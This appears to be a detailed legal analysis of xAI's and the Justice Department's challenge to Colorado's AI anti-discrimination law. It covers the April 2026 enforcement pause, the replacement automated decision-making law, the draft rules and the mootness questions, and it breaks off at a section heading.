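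But a state may not encourage private discrimination. In 1964 California voters amended their constitution to give property owners absolute discretion over whom they sold or rented to. The Supreme Court struck down the amendment, 5–4, in *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), because it went beyond repealing fair-housing laws by giving private discrimination constitutional protection, which involved the state in that discrimination.

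"Authorized" is too strong a word for what Colorado's exception did. The final law expressly preserved every other right, claim and remedy, so an applicant rejected because he was white could still have sued under Title VII. The exception meant only that the attorney general could not treat the same conduct as algorithmic discrimination under this law.

This doesn't defeat the claim, however. If a state punished employers for rejecting Black applicants but not for rejecting white ones, the state itself would be protecting people unequally, whatever private employers did. The department can argue that the exception worked the same way on a smaller scale. Colorado's better defense is that the exception covered only expansion of the pool, applied to any group, and left every decision about an individual applicant under the same ban.

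xAI also has to show that the exception injured xAI. It says the exception pushed it toward preferences, but a product as general as Grok could hardly have qualified. A recruiter whose competitor used the exception, or an applicant who missed an opportunity because of it, would have a more direct grievance.

### The evidence Colorado would need

If a court found a racial classification in the law, Colorado would struggle to defend it. The leading case is *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), which concerned a city rule reserving work for minority-owned builders. Richmond's population was half Black, but minority-owned firms had received only 0.67 percent of its main construction contracts over five years. The Supreme Court did not accept this as proof of discrimination. It wanted a comparison with the number of minority-owned firms qualified to do the work, along with evidence of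 who had discriminated.

Richmond's program also covered groups such as Aleuts, although the city had no evidence of ever discriminating against them. xAI applies the same example to Boulder. It argues that an exception for any kind of diversity, across eight fields from education to legal services, cannot be a remedy for specific wrongs. It quotes a 2024 decision in which a federal court in Texas said the government must show the "who, what, when, where, why, and how" of past discrimination.

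Studies of biased chatbots would not replace the findings missing from the 2024 law, because they do not show which Colorado employers or lenders discriminated against whom. xAI also argues that the clause had no end point, since the law gave no way to tell when an employer had enough diversity or had made up for past discrimination.

Colorado could meet this standard only with evidence that its legislature did not gather. Denver had such evidence in *Concrete Works v. Denver* (2003), which xAI's complaint cites for the rule that a government needs a "strong basis in evidence". The city had commissioned studies comparing the work that minority- and women-owned builders received with their availability, and had gathered testimony about discrimination by banks and contractors. The appeals court that covers Colorado ruled for Denver, finding this evidence enough to justify contracting goals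 based on race and sex.

Some of xAI's other arguments do not apply to the exception. xAI quotes Governor Polis's objection to regulating results "regardless of intent" as evidence that the exception was too broad, but Polis was objecting to the law's main definition. The exception depended on a company's purpose. xAI also complains that the law did not protect poor people. The Constitution does not require a state to ban discrimination against them, though a court applying strict scrutiny might ask whether outreach to poorer applicants of every race would have worked as well.

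### Could a court remove the exception?

The 2024 law has no clause on what happens if part of it is invalid, so a general Colorado statute applies. It requires courts to keep the valid parts unless they depend so heavily on the invalid part that the legislature would not have passed them without it. The duty of care, the notices and the risk assessments all work without the diversity exception, so a court would very likely keep them.

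The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), an equal-protection case. It held that a citizenship law unconstitutionally favored unmarried mothers over unmarried fathers, and it removed the mothers' advantage for the future instead of extending it to fathers.

As in the robocall case, xAI could win Count VI and still have to meet every duty it sued to avoid. The Justice Department would almost certainly need to win Count One to block the whole law on equal-protection grounds.

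## What did the order of April 27, 2026 stop, and for how long?

No judge has yet considered whether any of these claims is right. Fifteen days after xAI sued, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado jointly asked the court to put the case on hold. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung, who handles preliminary matters for Chief Judge Domenico, agreed on the next working day, April 27. The docket entry for his order, available from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, contains three main provisions:

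1. The attorney general may not start enforcement, or even open an investigation, over violations that occur on or before the 14th day after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
2. xAI must make that request, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado finally adopts rules to implement the 2024 law or a law that replaces it.
3. All other deadlines in the case, including Colorado's deadline to answer, are on hold until the court decides the request.

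### An agreed pause, not a preliminary injunction

A judge did "block" the law, as news reports often said, but Colorado had offered to accept the block. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) cites *String Cheese Incident*, a 2006 decision of the same court about when to pause a case. Under that decision, a judge considers the plaintiff's interest in moving quickly, the burden on the defendant, the court's convenience, the interests of people outside the case, and the public interest. Chung addressed all five in one sentence, without considering whether xAI was likely to win or would suffer irreparable harm without the order. A judge must consider both before granting a preliminary injunction against a state's wishes.

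Federal law bars Chung, as a magistrate judge, from ruling on an injunction request unless every party consents, and the docket shows that not all of them did. Domenico will therefore decide xAI's motion, though he may ask Chung for a recommendation.

Chung found that the pause "does not negatively impact nonparties" but did not explain why. The job applicants and borrowers the law was supposed to protect had no lawyer in the case. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the delay would leave people exposed to "real and documented harms", according to StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026).

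So far, however, they have lost almost nothing because of the order. The 2024 law never took effect, so Weiser had no violations to pursue. The order can't make a practical difference until January 1, 2027, when the main duties of the 2026 law begin.

### The calendar

The order has no fixed end date. Its length depends on when Colorado adopts its rules and when the court rules on xAI's motion. The attorney general must adopt rules before January 1, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. His office promised a revised draft by September 23, but the draft is dated October 6, and the rules were still in draft at the public hearing on October 26. The docket, last updated on November 16, shows no injunction motion.

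If the attorney general adopts the final rules on December 1, 2026, xAI's motion is due on December 29. If the court then rules on March 31, 2027, the order protects conduct through April 14. If the attorney general instead adopts the rules on December 31, the motion is due on January 28, and the ruling and the end of the protection will probably come later too.

Under the order, xAI's 28 days to file its motion begin only when the state adopts rules, so xAI has not missed its deadline. Bloomberg Government reported that the 28 days could also begin when lawmakers passed a replacement for the 2024 law, which would have made the motion due in June 2026, but the order does not include that condition.

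The order bars enforcement based on when a violation happens, not when the attorney general acts. Suppose that on February 10, 2027, the Denver mortgage broker fails to give an applicant a notice that the 2026 law requires, and xAI then loses its motion on March 31. The attorney general can never pursue the broker for that missing notice. If the broker leaves out another notice on April 15, the order does not protect him.

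This protects companies more than an ordinary pause, after which a state might be able to punish what happened in the meantime. It also gives them some of the time they have been asking for. The US Chamber of Commerce wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the duties under them. Crenshaw complains on the Chamber's behalf that the attorney general's office has offered only a nonbinding statement that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The April 27 order binds the office, and on the assumed dates it would give companies three and a half months after January 1.

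The order sets no deadline for the court's ruling, so a slow decision would extend everyone's protection from enforcement. The order also has no provision for what happens if xAI never files its motion. Read literally, it would then ban enforcement forever, although Colorado could ask the court to lift the ban because xAI had missed its deadline.

A victory for xAI could also leave other companies worse off. The ban ends 14 days after the ruling whichever side wins, so if the court grants the narrow injunction xAI asked for, which covers only xAI, its competitors and customers will then lose their protection. The Justice Department wants a broader injunction, but the order's timetable depends only on xAI's motion.

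### Does it protect every company or only xAI?

Law firms have described the order's scope differently. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) and Baker McKenzie (2026) treat the order as a general ban on enforcement.

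The ban covers "alleged violations" of the law without limiting who commits them, so it is not restricted to alleged violations by xAI. The order mentions xAI only in connection with the company's motion and earlier filing.

The confusion probably arose because there were two joint motions on April 24. xAI and Weiser filed the first. Later that day the Justice Department, which had just become a party, filed a revised version for all three. The Denver Gazette's *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) says the April 24 motion contained a promise not to enforce the law against xAI. The article doesn't mention that there were two motions, but it was most likely describing the first. Chung granted the revised motion and dismissed the original as moot.

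Brett Shumate, the head of the Justice Department's Civil Division, wrote on May 1 that Colorado had agreed not to enforce the law "against ANY AI company", according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026).

The order's breadth does not necessarily conflict with *Trump v. CASA*, in which the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people who have not sued. *CASA* concerned orders that judges had imposed on an unwilling government. In a 1986 case about promotions in Cleveland's fire department, the Court said that parties may agree to broader relief than a judge could have ordered after a trial.

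It is less certain whether a company outside the case could enforce the order. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 71 lets outsiders enforce an order that grants them relief, but Colorado could argue that this one benefits the Denver broker only incidentally. In practice, xAI or the Justice Department could complain to the court on the broker's behalf.

### Does it cover the 2026 law?

The ban on enforcement also covers any law "enacted during this legislative session" that replaces or amends the 2024 law. The 2026 law replaces the 2024 law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals and reenacts the part of the state code that contained the 2024 law, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) describes the change in the same way.

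Someone could argue that Colorado enacted the 2026 law one day too late for the order to cover it. The Denver Gazette gave May 13 as the last day of the session. That was its 120th day, the most that Colorado's constitution allows. Polis signed the bill on May 14, and a bill normally becomes law when the governor signs it.

This argument is weak. When the parties wrote their agreement, the session had less than three weeks left and nobody had introduced a bill, so they must have expected any replacement to pass at the last minute. Colorado's governor has 30 days after the session ends to act on such bills, and Polis signed the 2024 law nine days after that year's session ended. The parties' motion, in a passage quoted by StateScoop, also refers to legislation that might be enacted "during the 2026 Regular Session of the Colorado General Assembly", which is a natural way to describe a bill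 the legislature passes in that session.

The rest of the order also suggests that the ban covers the 2026 law. xAI's deadline depends on rules for "any legislation that may replace or amend" the 2024 law, with no mention of the session. If the ban did not cover the 2026 law, xAI would have to wait for that law's rules before filing its motion but would have no protection from the law while the court considered the motion. xAI and the Justice Department probably did not want that.

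Colorado could cite its recent promise to focus on egregious violations, which would be unnecessary if it could not enforce the 2026 law at all for the first few months. But the promise could just as well apply to the period after the order ends. Weiser's office does not seem to have taken a public position on the question, and no court has ruled on it.

The order probably does not cover Colorado's other AI law from 2026, the Chatbot Safety Act, because that act adds duties on a different subject and does not change the ones xAI sued over. The act also takes effect on January 1, and it matters a good deal to xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Among other things, it requires chatbot companies to estimate users' ages and respond to signs of suicide risk. xAI could still call the act legislation "amending" the 2024 law, since the Colorado Attorney General describes it as amending "section 17",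 apparently the same part of the state code that held the 2024 law.

### A new attorney general

Weiser will soon stop being the defendant because he won the November 2026 election for governor (Paul, 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*). Jena Griswold defeated the Republican Michael Allen in the race to succeed him as attorney general (KOAA News 5, 2026, *Democrat Jena Griswold projected to become Colorado’s next Attorney General*). Under Colorado's constitution, both new terms begin on the second Tuesday of January, January 12, 2027.

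Griswold will take Weiser's place in the case under Rule 25(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Chung's order restrains "the defendant", so it will apply to her from January 12 without anyone having to ask for a new one.

Griswold could ask the court to change the order or end it early, since judges can revise such orders during a case. She would probably need a better reason than disagreeing with her predecessor. xAI put off its motion in return for the ban on enforcement, so it would be unfair to lift the ban while still holding xAI to the delay.

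Weiser's other assurances do not bind Griswold in the same way. In the joint motion, he said that he did not "intend" to enforce the law or its replacement until the rules were final. That described his plans, and Chung did not include it in the order. Griswold is also free to drop the office's policy of focusing on egregious violations.

On the assumed dates, she would have to decide almost immediately how to defend the state. The Denver court normally allows 21 days to respond to a motion, so if xAI files on December 29, Colorado's response would be due on January 19, a week after she takes office. As governor, Weiser can sign or veto changes to the law, but he will no longer control its defense in court.

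### What the order leaves alone

The order does not suspend either law or prevent the state from writing rules. Companies will have to comply with the 2026 law starting January 1, even though the attorney general cannot yet punish them for ignoring it.

Other laws against discrimination apply as before. Suppose a lender turns down a Latino applicant in February 2027 because of a flawed AI summary. The attorney general could not investigate whether the lender had given the notices the 2026 law requires. But the applicant could still sue under federal fair-lending law if he had evidence of unlawful discrimination, and state and federal civil-rights agencies could investigate. The attorney general keeps his powers under other statutes, so he could sue a company that deceived consumers about what its AI does.

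### Why everyone agreed

xAI got what it most needed from a preliminary injunction without having to prove anything. That was worth a lot, since judges in California and Minnesota have refused its requests for injunctions against other state laws. xAI also avoided the expense of attacking a law that the legislature was about to rewrite, and kept the right to revise its complaint afterward. The Justice Department got protection for the whole industry within three days of joining the case, which Shumate called a "huge win for the American people".

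Colorado gave up less than Shumate implied. According to the joint motion, Weiser did not plan to write rules until the legislative session ended or to enforce the law until the rules were final. Since 2024, he had wanted lawmakers to delay or repair the law. If he had fought an injunction in May or June, he would have been defending a text that hardly anyone in the state government wanted to keep, and he would have risked a ruling against the state on speech or equal protection that xAI could later use against the replacement law.

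Weiser conceded none of the constitutional claims, so Cole goes too far in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* by calling him "a defendant who stopped defending". Shortly before the order, Weiser's spokesman said the office would "do our talking in our court papers" (Miami Herald, 2026).

Still, Weiser promised more than his own plans required. He could have agreed to wait only until the rules were final, but he gave up enforcement until two weeks after a ruling that might come months later. His promise applies to every company, and the state can never go back to punish the violations it covers. If the 2026 law survives xAI's challenge, Colorado will have lost the first months of enforcement because of that promise.

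## What did Colorado put in place of the 2024 law?

Four days after the April 27 order, Senator Rodriguez introduced a bill to replace the 2024 law, and Governor Polis signed it within two weeks. The 2026 law no longer requires companies to prevent discrimination by AI. Developers must document their systems for the businesses that use them. Those businesses must tell people when AI has influenced a decision that went against them, let them correct wrong data, and usually offer human review.

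### How the bill passed

The Senate received the bill on May 1, 2026, and passed it 34 to 1 on May 7. The House passed an amended version 57 to 6 on May 9, and the Senate accepted the changes on May 12, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2024 law had faced more opposition in both chambers.

The four main sponsors were all Democrats: Rodriguez, Senate President James Coleman, and Representatives Monica Duran and Jennifer Bacon. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site, also lists a Republican senator, Mark Baisley. Representative Titone, who had removed her name from the 2025 delay bill, added her name to this one.

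xAI's lawsuit probably had less to do with this than the dates suggest. The legislature had failed twice in 2025 to fix the law, then passed a replacement 33 days after xAI sued. But the governor's working group had agreed on a draft on March 17, more than three weeks before the suit. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described that draft on March 23. It included notices after adverse decisions, human review, three years of record-keeping and a single combined notice for credit decisions, all of which are in the final law.

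Legislators also had a deadline unrelated to xAI, because the 2024 law's duties were due to start on June 30. If anything, the April 27 order eased that pressure.

Coleman said in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that the bill reflected "years of work". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) points to wider worries about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's efforts against state AI laws and the European Union's agreement to delay its own AI Act. The European agreement came in May, too late to have influenced the March draft. The lawsuit may have persuaded some legislators not to let another session end without a bill, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

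### Which systems the law covers

The 2026 law regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT). This is technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. Nearly all the duties concern "covered" ADMT, meaning ADMT that materially influences a consequential decision.

Under the signed text from the Colorado General Assembly, an output materially influences a decision only if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring candidates. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

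Under the 2024 law, it was enough that the AI's contribution could have altered the outcome. Suppose a landlord reads a low software score for an applicant, then calls her previous landlord and learns that she left owing six months' rent. He rejects her because of the debt, and would have done so whatever the score. The 2024 law probably applied to this decision because the score could have changed it, but the 2026 law probably does not because the score had no effect on the outcome.

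Another change matters more for language models. Under the 2026 law, a tool is not ADMT if a person uses it solely to summarize, organize, translate or draft information for human review. The definition of a consequential decision has a similar exclusion, as long as the system does not produce a score, ranking, recommendation, prediction or "other inference" that materially influences the result. The law therefore probably does not cover the judge in xAI's example, who relied on an AI-made spreadsheet of clerkship applicants.

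The law also excludes chatbots that answer consumers' questions, provided they are not marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions and their use policy prohibits using the output in such decisions. To qualify, xAI may need to restore and broaden the ban on high-stakes automated decisions that its consumer terms no longer state explicitly.

The new law covers decisions about education, employment, housing in Colorado, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It drops legal services, which the 2024 law covered, and excludes advertising, content moderation and fraud prevention. It still protects Colorado residents, and now also protects anyone whom a company doing business in Colorado is evaluating for access to an opportunity there.

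Hospitals and doctors are newly exempt from most of the law when they treat patients, but only if they operate from a location in Colorado. Banks lost the conditional exemption that the 2024 law gave companies under strict federal supervision. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* predicts that this change will bring many more businesses under the law. The new law has no exemption for small companies or nonprofits.

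Even so, Colorado's new law is broader than California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California's rules apply only if a business makes a significant decision without real human involvement. Colorado's law can apply even when a tool only assists a human.

### What developers and deployers must do

A developer must give each business customer a statement of the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and risks, and categories of training data (as far as the developer knows them). It must also provide instructions for use, monitoring and human review, along with any information the customer needs to write its own notices. When the system changes in an important way, the developer must tell customers within a reasonable time. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured,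 sold or licensed the system for influencing consequential decisions.

A deployer must tell people before it uses covered ADMT in a decision. A prominent public notice, such as a link beside an online application form, is enough.

The more detailed notice comes after an "adverse outcome", which includes a rejection and also some offers on much worse terms than similar people receive. Within 30 days, the deployer must:

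- describe the decision and the part the ADMT played in it, in plain language
- explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and what personal data it used and from where
- explain the person's rights to correct data and to ask for a human review.

The right to correction covers facts, not opinions, predictions or scores. A job applicant could fix a wrong employment date but could not demand a higher score, though she could ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output. Deployers have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute does not define that phrase, and companies with thousands of applicants will surely rely on it.

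Lenders already send notices to rejected applicants under federal credit law. They can add the Colorado information to those notices instead of sending a second one.

### What survives from the 2024 law

The legislature removed the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the diversity exception. It also removed the definition of algorithmic discrimination, so the exception to that definition was no longer needed.

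| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
| Diversity exception | Yes | None |
| Risk program and impact assessments | Most deployers with 50 or more employees | None |
| When AI's role in a decision counts | The output could alter the result | The output affects the result |
| Documents for customers | Uses, data, limits, bias testing and repairs | Uses, data, limits and instructions |
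| Developer's public website statement | Yes | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, and a public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a bad result | Main reasons and AI's role | The decision and AI's role |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defense the company had to prove | 60 days in many cases, until 2030 |
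| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | The same |

The legislature also dropped the 2024 law's exemption for obligations that would adversely affect free speech. The 2026 law omits the earlier general duty to tell consumers that they are dealing with AI, though the Chatbot Safety Act has a similar rule for chatbots.

The 2026 law replaces the 2024 law on January 1, 2027, but it does not postpone the old duties, which were due to start on June 30, 2026. On a literal reading, those duties have applied since then. In practice, the 2024 law has never operated. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer, according to Lowenstein's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*, and the April 27 order stops him from penalizing violations from that period.

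### Penalties and private lawsuits

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must first send the company a notice and give it 60 days to do so. He can skip this step if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The legislature does not seem to expect much enforcement at first. For the budget year that began in July 2026, it gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the new law, assuming the work would need four-tenths of one employee.

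The new law still addresses discrimination in a separate section, which provides that developers and deployers "may be held liable" under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws when covered ADMT materially influenced the decision. The section divides responsibility according to fault, the issue that ended the August 2025 deal. If a court finds a lender 70 percent at fault for a $100,000 loss and a developer 30 percent, the lender would normally owe $70,000 and the developer $30,000. The developer owes nothing under this section if the lender used the system in a way the developer did not intend, market or contract for.

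This section could cost developers more than any other, because existing civil-rights laws mainly bind employers, lenders and landlords. But the law also says it creates no new right to sue, so courts will have to decide whether a rejected applicant can use the existing laws against a company like xAI. Developers also cannot use their contracts to make customers pay for the developers' own discrimination. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately.

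### The attorney general's rules

The statute leaves much of the detail to the attorney general, who must adopt rules on adverse-outcome notices and consumer rights by January 1, 2027. Weiser's office took informal comments until July 13 and filed a first draft on August 11. It issued a revised draft on October 6 and held the public hearing on October 26. The office does not appear to have adopted final rules by late November.

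The August draft would have required more of companies than the statute explicitly does. The legislature required deployers to describe a decision and the AI's role in it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also have required them to give the principal reasons for the decision, which the 2024 law had required and the 2026 law does not mention. Companies could have cited "credit score and length of employment" as reasons, but not "internal standards." If a score contributed to the result, the company would have had to disclose it.

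A deployer that could not accurately explain why its system had influenced the decision would have violated the law. That could be a serious problem for anyone who uses a language model to score people, because a model can give a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. The department can argue that people must know the reasons for a decision to understand the AI's role in it. Companies can answer that the legislature had required reasons two years earlier and could have done so again.

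The same draft would have required companies that build products on another company's model to collect that developer's documents as far as possible and pass them on to customers. This would have applied, for example, to a software firm that used xAI's Grok in a loan-screening product.

The October draft's most disputed provision presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the result. A company can rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. The law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that a similar presumption in the August draft would cover a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top of it (Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*).

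Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. If an experienced recruiter and an accurate tool both reject an unqualified applicant, the presumption applies even though the recruiter didn't need the tool. The Chamber wants the rule to depend on how independent and well informed the reviewer was. The Chamber is right that good tools will trigger the presumption more often than bad ones. But applicants cannot know how a recruiter used a score, while the recruiter can, so it makes sense to ask the employer for the evidence. The drawback is that employers will have to keep records of how people reached their decisions, even when the AI played little part.

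The Chamber also opposes a requirement to name each source of personal data, such as a particular data broker, school or former employer. It argues that the statute's reference to "types, categories, and sources" would be redundant if companies had to name every source. This argument is weak because categories describe the data, while sources are where it came from. A borrower told only that a company used her "payment history" can't tell who reported a missed payment, which she needs to know if the report is wrong. The Chamber's objection is stronger for data that passed through several parties. Under the October draft, deployers are presumed to know where their suppliers got their information, but a small business may have no practical way to find out.

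People could demand to see the scores and rankings a system gave them, and the Chamber also fears they could use these to work out how a fraud model operates. A company that did not hold the relevant data would have 15 days to list every third party that did. The Chamber asks for 45 days, and says Colorado has published no estimate of what the rules would cost. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups at the hearing also asked for more time to comply and warned of conflicts with existing laws.

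The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which advocates for children, called the draft rules a positive step but asked for stronger ones. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified at the hearing that many of the provisions would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

### The Denver broker under the new law

The mortgage broker from the earlier example might have no obligations under the 2026 law. He only has Grok summarize applicants' finances for his own review, which is close to a use the legislature excluded. If Grok misreads a self-employed woman's tax return and the broker rejects her because of it, she may have no right to an explanation, though the 2024 law would have given her one. The attorney general could argue that working out someone's income from several documents is an "inference", but a simple total looks more like a summary.

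The law would almost certainly apply if Grok also rated each application as strong or weak and the broker sent only the strong ones to lenders. If xAI had sold or licensed Grok for this kind of work, it would have to give him documents. He would have to give public notice, and after rejecting the woman he would have 30 days to explain the decision, Grok's part in it and her rights. She could correct the income figure and ask for a human review. Having only 12 employees would not exempt him from these requirements.

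If he noticed that Grok regularly understated the incomes of Latino applicants, he would no longer have to tell the attorney general. If he told xAI, the company might have to list the problem among Grok's known limitations and notify its other business customers, but the 2026 law would not require xAI to fix it.

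## Can the lawsuit continue against the new law?

xAI's claim about developer documents can probably continue after the 2026 law replaces the 2024 law on January 1, 2027, but the equal-protection claims, which gave the Justice Department its right to join, probably cannot. The new law drops most of what xAI objected to in April, and the Constitution lets federal courts decide only live disputes. If a dispute ends while a case is pending, the case is "moot", and the judge must dismiss it even if the plaintiff had a good claim when it sued.

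### When a repeal ends a case

A plaintiff who sues to block a law usually has nothing left to win once the legislature repeals it. In a 1972 case about a tax exemption for a Miami church's parking lot, Florida changed its law while the case was before the Supreme Court. The Court sent the case back so the plaintiffs could show that the old law still had some force or amend their complaint to challenge the new one.

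A case can also continue if the replacement law repeats the original harm. Jacksonville, Florida, reserved 10 percent of its spending on city contracts for minority-owned businesses. Contractors sued, and 22 days after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, the city replaced the program with a milder one. The Court held in 1993 that the case was not moot because the new program still disadvantaged the contractors "in the same fundamental way", even if it hurt them less. The Tenth Circuit used this test in 2000, after Colorado amended a campaign-finance law that political groups had challenged. Under the test, a case is not moot if the new statute is similar enough to the old one that "the challenged conduct continues".

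A challenge to a repealed law can also continue if the government is likely to bring the law back. Mesquite, Texas, dropped part of a licensing rule for amusement arcades during a lawsuit but said it would restore that part if it won, so the Supreme Court still decided the case in 1982. By contrast, the Tenth Circuit dismissed a challenge to an amended Oklahoma law in 2001 because nothing suggested that the legislature would return to the old version. Colorado's case looks much more like Oklahoma's. Only seven legislators voted against the 2026 law, and Weiser, the next governor, had wanted to change the old one since 2024.

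The 2024 law might still have some force because its duties formally began on June 30, 2026, and under a general Colorado statute, repealing a law does not cancel penalties that companies have already incurred. The April 27 order blocks those penalties, but interim orders usually end when a court dismisses the case. Colorado would have a better argument for dismissal if it made a binding promise never to penalize anyone for violations during the six months after June 30.

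A claim for damages can also keep a case going, but xAI asked only for a declaration, an injunction and its legal fees, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Seeking legal fees is not enough to keep a case going.

### Why the order mentions an amended complaint

The governor's working group had already published its draft replacement when the parties wrote their agreement, so they tied xAI's injunction motion to the rules for whichever law Colorado ended up with. The order also directs xAI to file an amended complaint "if necessary".

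An amended complaint replaces the original, so xAI could drop its claims about the old law and challenge the new one without having to argue mootness. It would also keep the ban on enforcement, which would not carry over to a new lawsuit.

The order mentions only xAI's complaint. The Justice Department's complaint also challenges the 2024 law, but the department could probably amend the complaint without permission. Federal rules normally let a party do this once, until 21 days after the other side responds, and Colorado has not responded.

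### What is left to challenge

The last column of this table shows how likely a court is to hear each claim against the 2026 law, not how likely the claim is to win.

| Claim | Main target in the 2024 law | Nearest target in the 2026 law | Chance of a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech (xAI, Count I) | Duty to prevent discrimination | Liability under older discrimination laws | Low |
| Disclosure (xAI, Count II) | Customer documents, website statement, reports to the state | Customer documents | High |
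| Reach (xAI, Count III) | Decisions about residents anywhere | Mostly the same | Moderate |
| Interstate burden (xAI, Count IV) | Cost of changing Grok nationwide | Cost of documents | Moderate |
| Vagueness (xAI, Count V) | "Reasonable care", "substantial factor" | "Materially influence" | Moderate |
| Forced discrimination (Justice Department, Count One) | Duty to prevent discrimination | Liability under older discrimination laws | Low |
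| Diversity exception (xAI, Count VI; Justice Department, Count Two) | The exception | None | Almost none |

Count I depends on xAI being required to change what Grok says, and the 2026 law does not require that. The closest substitute is a section providing that developers "may be held liable" under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. xAI could argue that fear of these lawsuits will push it to retrain Grok, just as the duty of care would have. But xAI has sued the attorney general, while rejected applicants and the state's civil-rights agency bring most cases under those laws. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that abortion clinics could not sue the Texas attorney general to stop lawsuits that only private citizens could bring. xAI would probably need to add other officials as defendants.

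Count II has a much better chance of continuing. xAI would still have to write documents for customers against its wishes, so the harm is the same kind as before, though smaller. The situation in Jacksonville was similar.

xAI may find it easier to continue this claim than to win it. The legislature removed the disclosures most open to challenge, including accounts of bias testing and repairs. Developers must still describe harmful uses, limitations and risks, but only "known" ones, so xAI can report what it has found instead of predicting discrimination. For example, if its tests show that Grok understates income from part-time jobs, xAI must tell customers who buy Grok for lending decisions. A developer that has never run such tests may have nothing to report, which unfortunately gives developers a reason not to test.

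xAI probably cannot challenge the notices to rejected applicants directly, because only deployers send them and xAI says it is not a deployer. It could object to giving customers the information they need for those notices. Some of that information, such as Grok's version number, is about as factual as a disclosure can be.

### A new argument about out-of-state clinics

Count III keeps its best example. The 2026 law still protects Colorado residents without requiring the decision to happen in the state, so it could apply when a Coloradan visits a clinic elsewhere that does business in Colorado. (Housing is different, because the law now covers only homes in Colorado.)

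The new law also gives xAI an argument it did not have in April. The health care exemption in the Colorado General Assembly's text covers a provider only if it is "operating from a location within Colorado". Suppose a clinic in Denver and a clinic in Salt Lake City both treat Coloradans by video and use Grok to decide whom to accept as patients. Only the Denver clinic is exempt, so xAI could owe documents to the Salt Lake City clinic but not to the Denver one.

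The Commerce Clause limit behind Counts III and IV is mainly meant to prevent states from favoring local businesses. In 2005 the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York laws that made it easier for local wineries than for out-of-state ones to ship wine to consumers. Colorado might defend its exemption for local clinics by saying it can supervise them in other ways, but it would need good evidence that the different treatment is necessary. But winning this argument would not help xAI much with lenders or employers, and a court could also solve the problem by ending the exemption.

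The rest of Count IV is weaker than before because xAI no longer has to change Grok nationwide. xAI did not point to a state with different rules in April, but it could now. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California requires a company to give notice before it collects the data, and that the notice must explain the right to opt out. Colorado's public notice does not need that explanation. But a lender could comply with both states' rules by giving the longer notice, and deployers would do most of the work rather than xAI.

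### Is "materially influence" too vague?

xAI would have to rewrite Count V, because the legislature removed the main terms it complained about. The obvious new target is "materially influence". A recruiter who reads a ranked list and hires the second person on it may honestly not know whether the ranking affected her choice.

The presumption of influence in the October draft rules would reduce the uncertainty, and companies could rebut it by showing, for example, that they consistently apply a fixed cut-off. Crenshaw also objects that the presumption goes beyond the statute. That may be true, but it wouldn't necessarily make the rule unclear. The objection belongs in a Colorado court anyway, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that federal judges cannot order state officials to follow their own state's law.

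Another of Crenshaw's complaints would better support a vagueness claim. A company that breaks the law "knowingly" or "repeatedly" can lose its 60 days to fix a violation. The US Chamber of Commerce wants the rules to say that these words mean systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. Without such a rule, a company that made two unrelated mistakes in a year could not be sure of getting the 60 days.

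### Does the Justice Department still have a claim?

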